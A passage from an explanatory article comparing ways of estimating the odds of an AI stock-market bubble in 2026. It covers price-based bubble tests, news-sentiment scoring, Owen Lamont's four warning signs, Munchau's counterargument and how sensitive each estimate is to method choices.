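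Atsiwo relies even more directly on a price test. He runs the Phillips, Shi and Yu test on the price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500, using 1940 to 1950 to start it, and labels each month from 1951 on as a bubble or not. A language model then scores each news headline as the probability that it is positive minus the probability that it is negative, so a headline with a 70 percent chance of being positive and a 10 percent chance of being negative scores 0.6. A machine-learning model combines these scores with economic indicators such as interest rates to predict the labels.

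The choice of labels matters most in this kind of model. If the price test wrongly marks a month as a bubble, the text model learns to copy the mistake, and its accuracy score improves when it does. The test is known to flag crashes as well as bubbles, because prices can also be explosive on the way down. Atsiwo's labelled periods include the crashes of 1987 and 2020. He tries to correct for this by splitting the flagged months into rising and collapsing ones, according to whether the average of a run of observations is above a fixed cutoff. This adds two settings, the length of the run and the cutoff.

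Using a price-earnings ratio instead of the price-dividend ratio could change the labels, and a model retrained on them might give different probabilities for the same headlines. The 97 and 40 percent readings have a similar weakness, because they depend on the start and end dates chosen for the 22 bubbles.

Cao and colleagues get their labels from a different price model. It assumes that a bubble accelerates towards a critical date on which it ends, with ever faster swings along the way. Without the swings, the formula is:

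ln p(t) = A + B × (c − t)^m

Here ln p(t) is the logarithm of the price, c is the critical date, and A, B and m are numbers fitted to past prices. During a bubble, B is negative and m is between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5, the logarithm of the price rises about twelve times as much in the last month as in a month three years earlier. The curve depends heavily on c, which nobody knows while the bubble is still growing.

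Cao and colleagues also include the tone of the news and a "hype index", the share of financial news devoted to a company, in their score. Technology companies get a lot of coverage in most years, so one version of the index adjusts for a company's market value. A chip maker with 12 percent of the news looks overexposed on the unadjusted index, but not on the adjusted one if it also makes up 12 percent of the market's value. In a test on US shares from 2018 to 2024, a trading strategy based on the score earned 34.13 percent a year. That period includes the early AI boom, but a trading profit doesn't show whether the score is a good estimate of the probability of a bubble.

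### Lamont's 70 percent

Owen Lamont, the portfolio manager who has written about bubble talk in 1929 and 1999, estimated the odds by judgement. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, "I think there is a 70% chance" of an AI bubble in the US stock market as of November 2026. His estimate covers the whole US market, while the London and Cambridge study's September readings cover AI shares.

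In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, Lamont looks for four signs of a bubble: prices that are too high by historical standards, investors who think prices are too high but expect them to keep rising, companies that sell unusually large amounts of new shares, and new investors entering the market. In December 2025 he found three of the four but still concluded that there was no bubble, because he gives more weight to overvaluation and share sales. His answer on overvaluation was only a weak yes, and companies were buying back more shares than they sold.

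His answer depended on his weights. Suppose each clear sign scores 1, a weak one 0.5 and a missing one 0. With equal weights, the December evidence averages 0.63. If overvaluation and share sales count for 40 percent each and the other two signs for 10 percent each, it averages 0.4. These scores and weights are invented, but they show how someone could reach the opposite answer from the same evidence.

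Lamont was already warning of a possible bubble by June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*. The missing sign had appeared by November, when US companies had issued $2.4 trillion of shares over 12 months, after subtracting buybacks. That was 3.1 percent of the market's total value, according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*. In it, Lamont argues that companies tend to sell shares when the shares are overpriced.

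SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion. It went public in June, and Lamont's method counts a newly public company at its full market value, not just the value of the shares it sold. Without SpaceX, the total is $192 billion, or about 0.25 percent of the market. The seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, issued a net $276 billion, so the remaining companies bought back about $84 billion more stock than they sold. Lamont told Lichtenberg that one company is not enough to make a wave, but that waves may look like this when a few companies dominate the market.

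The earlier figures seem to have changed as well. In his January article on the four signs, Lamont wrote that companies were buying back around $500 billion more shares a year than they sold, or 0.9 percent of the market. The newer figure for the 12 months to November 2025 is $69 billion. He has probably changed his data or his method, and net buybacks in the year before the reversal now look much closer to zero.

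Another of his signs depends on a cut-off. In Acadian Asset Management's *Getting bubbly*, he counted the sign as present only if at least 65 percent of investors in a Yale survey called the market too high. In July 2024 the figure was 61 percent, so the sign would have been present with a cut-off of 60 percent.

Lamont also has conditions for becoming certain, including a successful share sale by the AI company Anthropic and a wave of smaller companies joining the market, perhaps five a week. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in the week of his interview. They opened above $111 and fell below $100 within half an hour (Polemic Paine, 2026, *Scrabbling for a Reason*), and the wider market fell by more than 1 percent. The sale could count as a success because buyers paid well above the issue price, or as a warning because the market struggled to absorb $81 billion of new shares.

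It also shows how much Lamont's counting rule matters. At the issue price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Counting all of that would raise 12-month issuance from 3.1 to about 5 percent of the market, while counting only the new shares would raise it by about 0.1 percentage points.

### The case against a crash

Munchau (2026) dissented most sharply. In *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, he wrote on 9 November, during the sell-off, that the Nasdaq's 4.8 percent fall was "a correction, not a crash" and that the index was still well above its level of five years earlier. He argues that nobody can un-invent AI, and that rivalry with China gives any American government a strong reason not to cripple Nvidia. As an example of what the technology can do, he cites a media app he built in one night with ChatGPT and Claude, which he says would otherwise have cost him a fortune in software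 developers.

These are good reasons to expect AI to last, but they don't show what AI shares are worth. Britain's railways lasted too, and many investors in the railway mania still lost money. 中财网 reports that the London and Cambridge researchers accept that AI is highly productive and compare it with the early internet, when many companies that had raised huge sums failed. Munchau's argument would count against a bubble if it showed that AI companies will earn enough to justify their share prices. His app is weak evidence of that, because a company may earn very little from a tool even if it saves users a lot of money.

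His remark about the size of the fall is also out of date. By the middle of the month, the Nasdaq 100 had fallen 10 percent from its high, according to Polemic Paine. Further losses followed, but they do not disprove his point about the technology.

In October, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year at 6 percent, 24/7 Wall St. reported. This is compatible with either of the study's estimates. Assuming a burst requires a bubble, the traders' figure implies a 6.2 percent chance that an existing bubble bursts by December if the chance of a bubble is 97 percent, or a 15 percent chance if it is 40 percent.

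Both sides use evidence that appears in an index of magazine articles only if journalists write about it. Lamont looks at share sales, surveys and flows of money. For example, he noted in January that foreign investors had bought about 1 percent of all US shares over the past year. Munchau looks at the abilities of AI models and the interests of governments. Articles about powerful new models might raise a press index if they sound euphoric, although better models are a reason to expect higher profits.

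Valuations also depend on the method. One common measure is the equity premium, the extra return investors can expect from shares over safe government bonds. Lamont put it at 1.6 to 2.6 percent in late 2025, depending on the formula, compared with zero or less during the dot-com bubble. He also cited an estimate of 4 to 6 percent by the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Advisor Perspectives put the premium at around 1.1 percent in August 2026. Real interest rates have also risen by about one percentage point this year, which strengthens the case that shares are too expensive, but Lamont told Lichtenberg that the market "is not absurdly overvalued".

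### Is a gap from 97 to 40 percent unusual?

Large swings are also common with the other methods, though the study's gap is larger than any that can be calculated for them. The table compares the odds at the two ends of each range.

| What changes | Lower result | Higher result | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of fall that counts as a crash, 50 or 30 percent | 45 percent | 55 percent | 1.5 |
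| Curve or table, for a 100 percent gain | 35 percent | 53 percent | 2.1 |
| Run-up threshold, international sectors | 36 percent | 67 percent | 3.6 |
| Run-up threshold, US industries | 20 percent | 80 percent | 16 |
| Statistical model in the bubble study | about 40 percent | 97 percent | about 48 |

The first four rows all come from the run-up study, and they measure the chance of a crash, not of a bubble. The comparison also makes the bubble study look better than it should in one respect. The 20 and 80 percent figures describe different groups of industries, and an analyst who knows that an industry has gained 160 percent has a good reason to prefer the 80 percent figure. The 97 and 40 percent readings describe the same month and use the same articles, so there is no such reason to choose between them.

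Explosive-price tests can't go into the table because they usually produce a yes or a no, which hides how sensitive they are to their setup. If the critical value is 1.5, a month with a result of 1.4 is classed as normal and one with 1.6 as a bubble, and a different lag length could easily move a result that far. Readers see a firm start date for the bubble but not how close the result was to the critical value.

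Academic economists commonly publish several specifications to find out whether a result survives a change of method. Greenwood and colleagues report five thresholds in two samples and put further definitions in an appendix. Chen and colleagues test their news features on more than one measure of a bubble, and Saadaoui and his co-authors repeated their analysis with a second valuation measure. The result of the run-up study survives in the sense that the crash rate rises with the threshold in both samples, though the level of the crash rate changes a great deal.

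Press warnings were unusually strong in September 2026 under all three of the study's models, but a bubble was more likely than not under only one of them.
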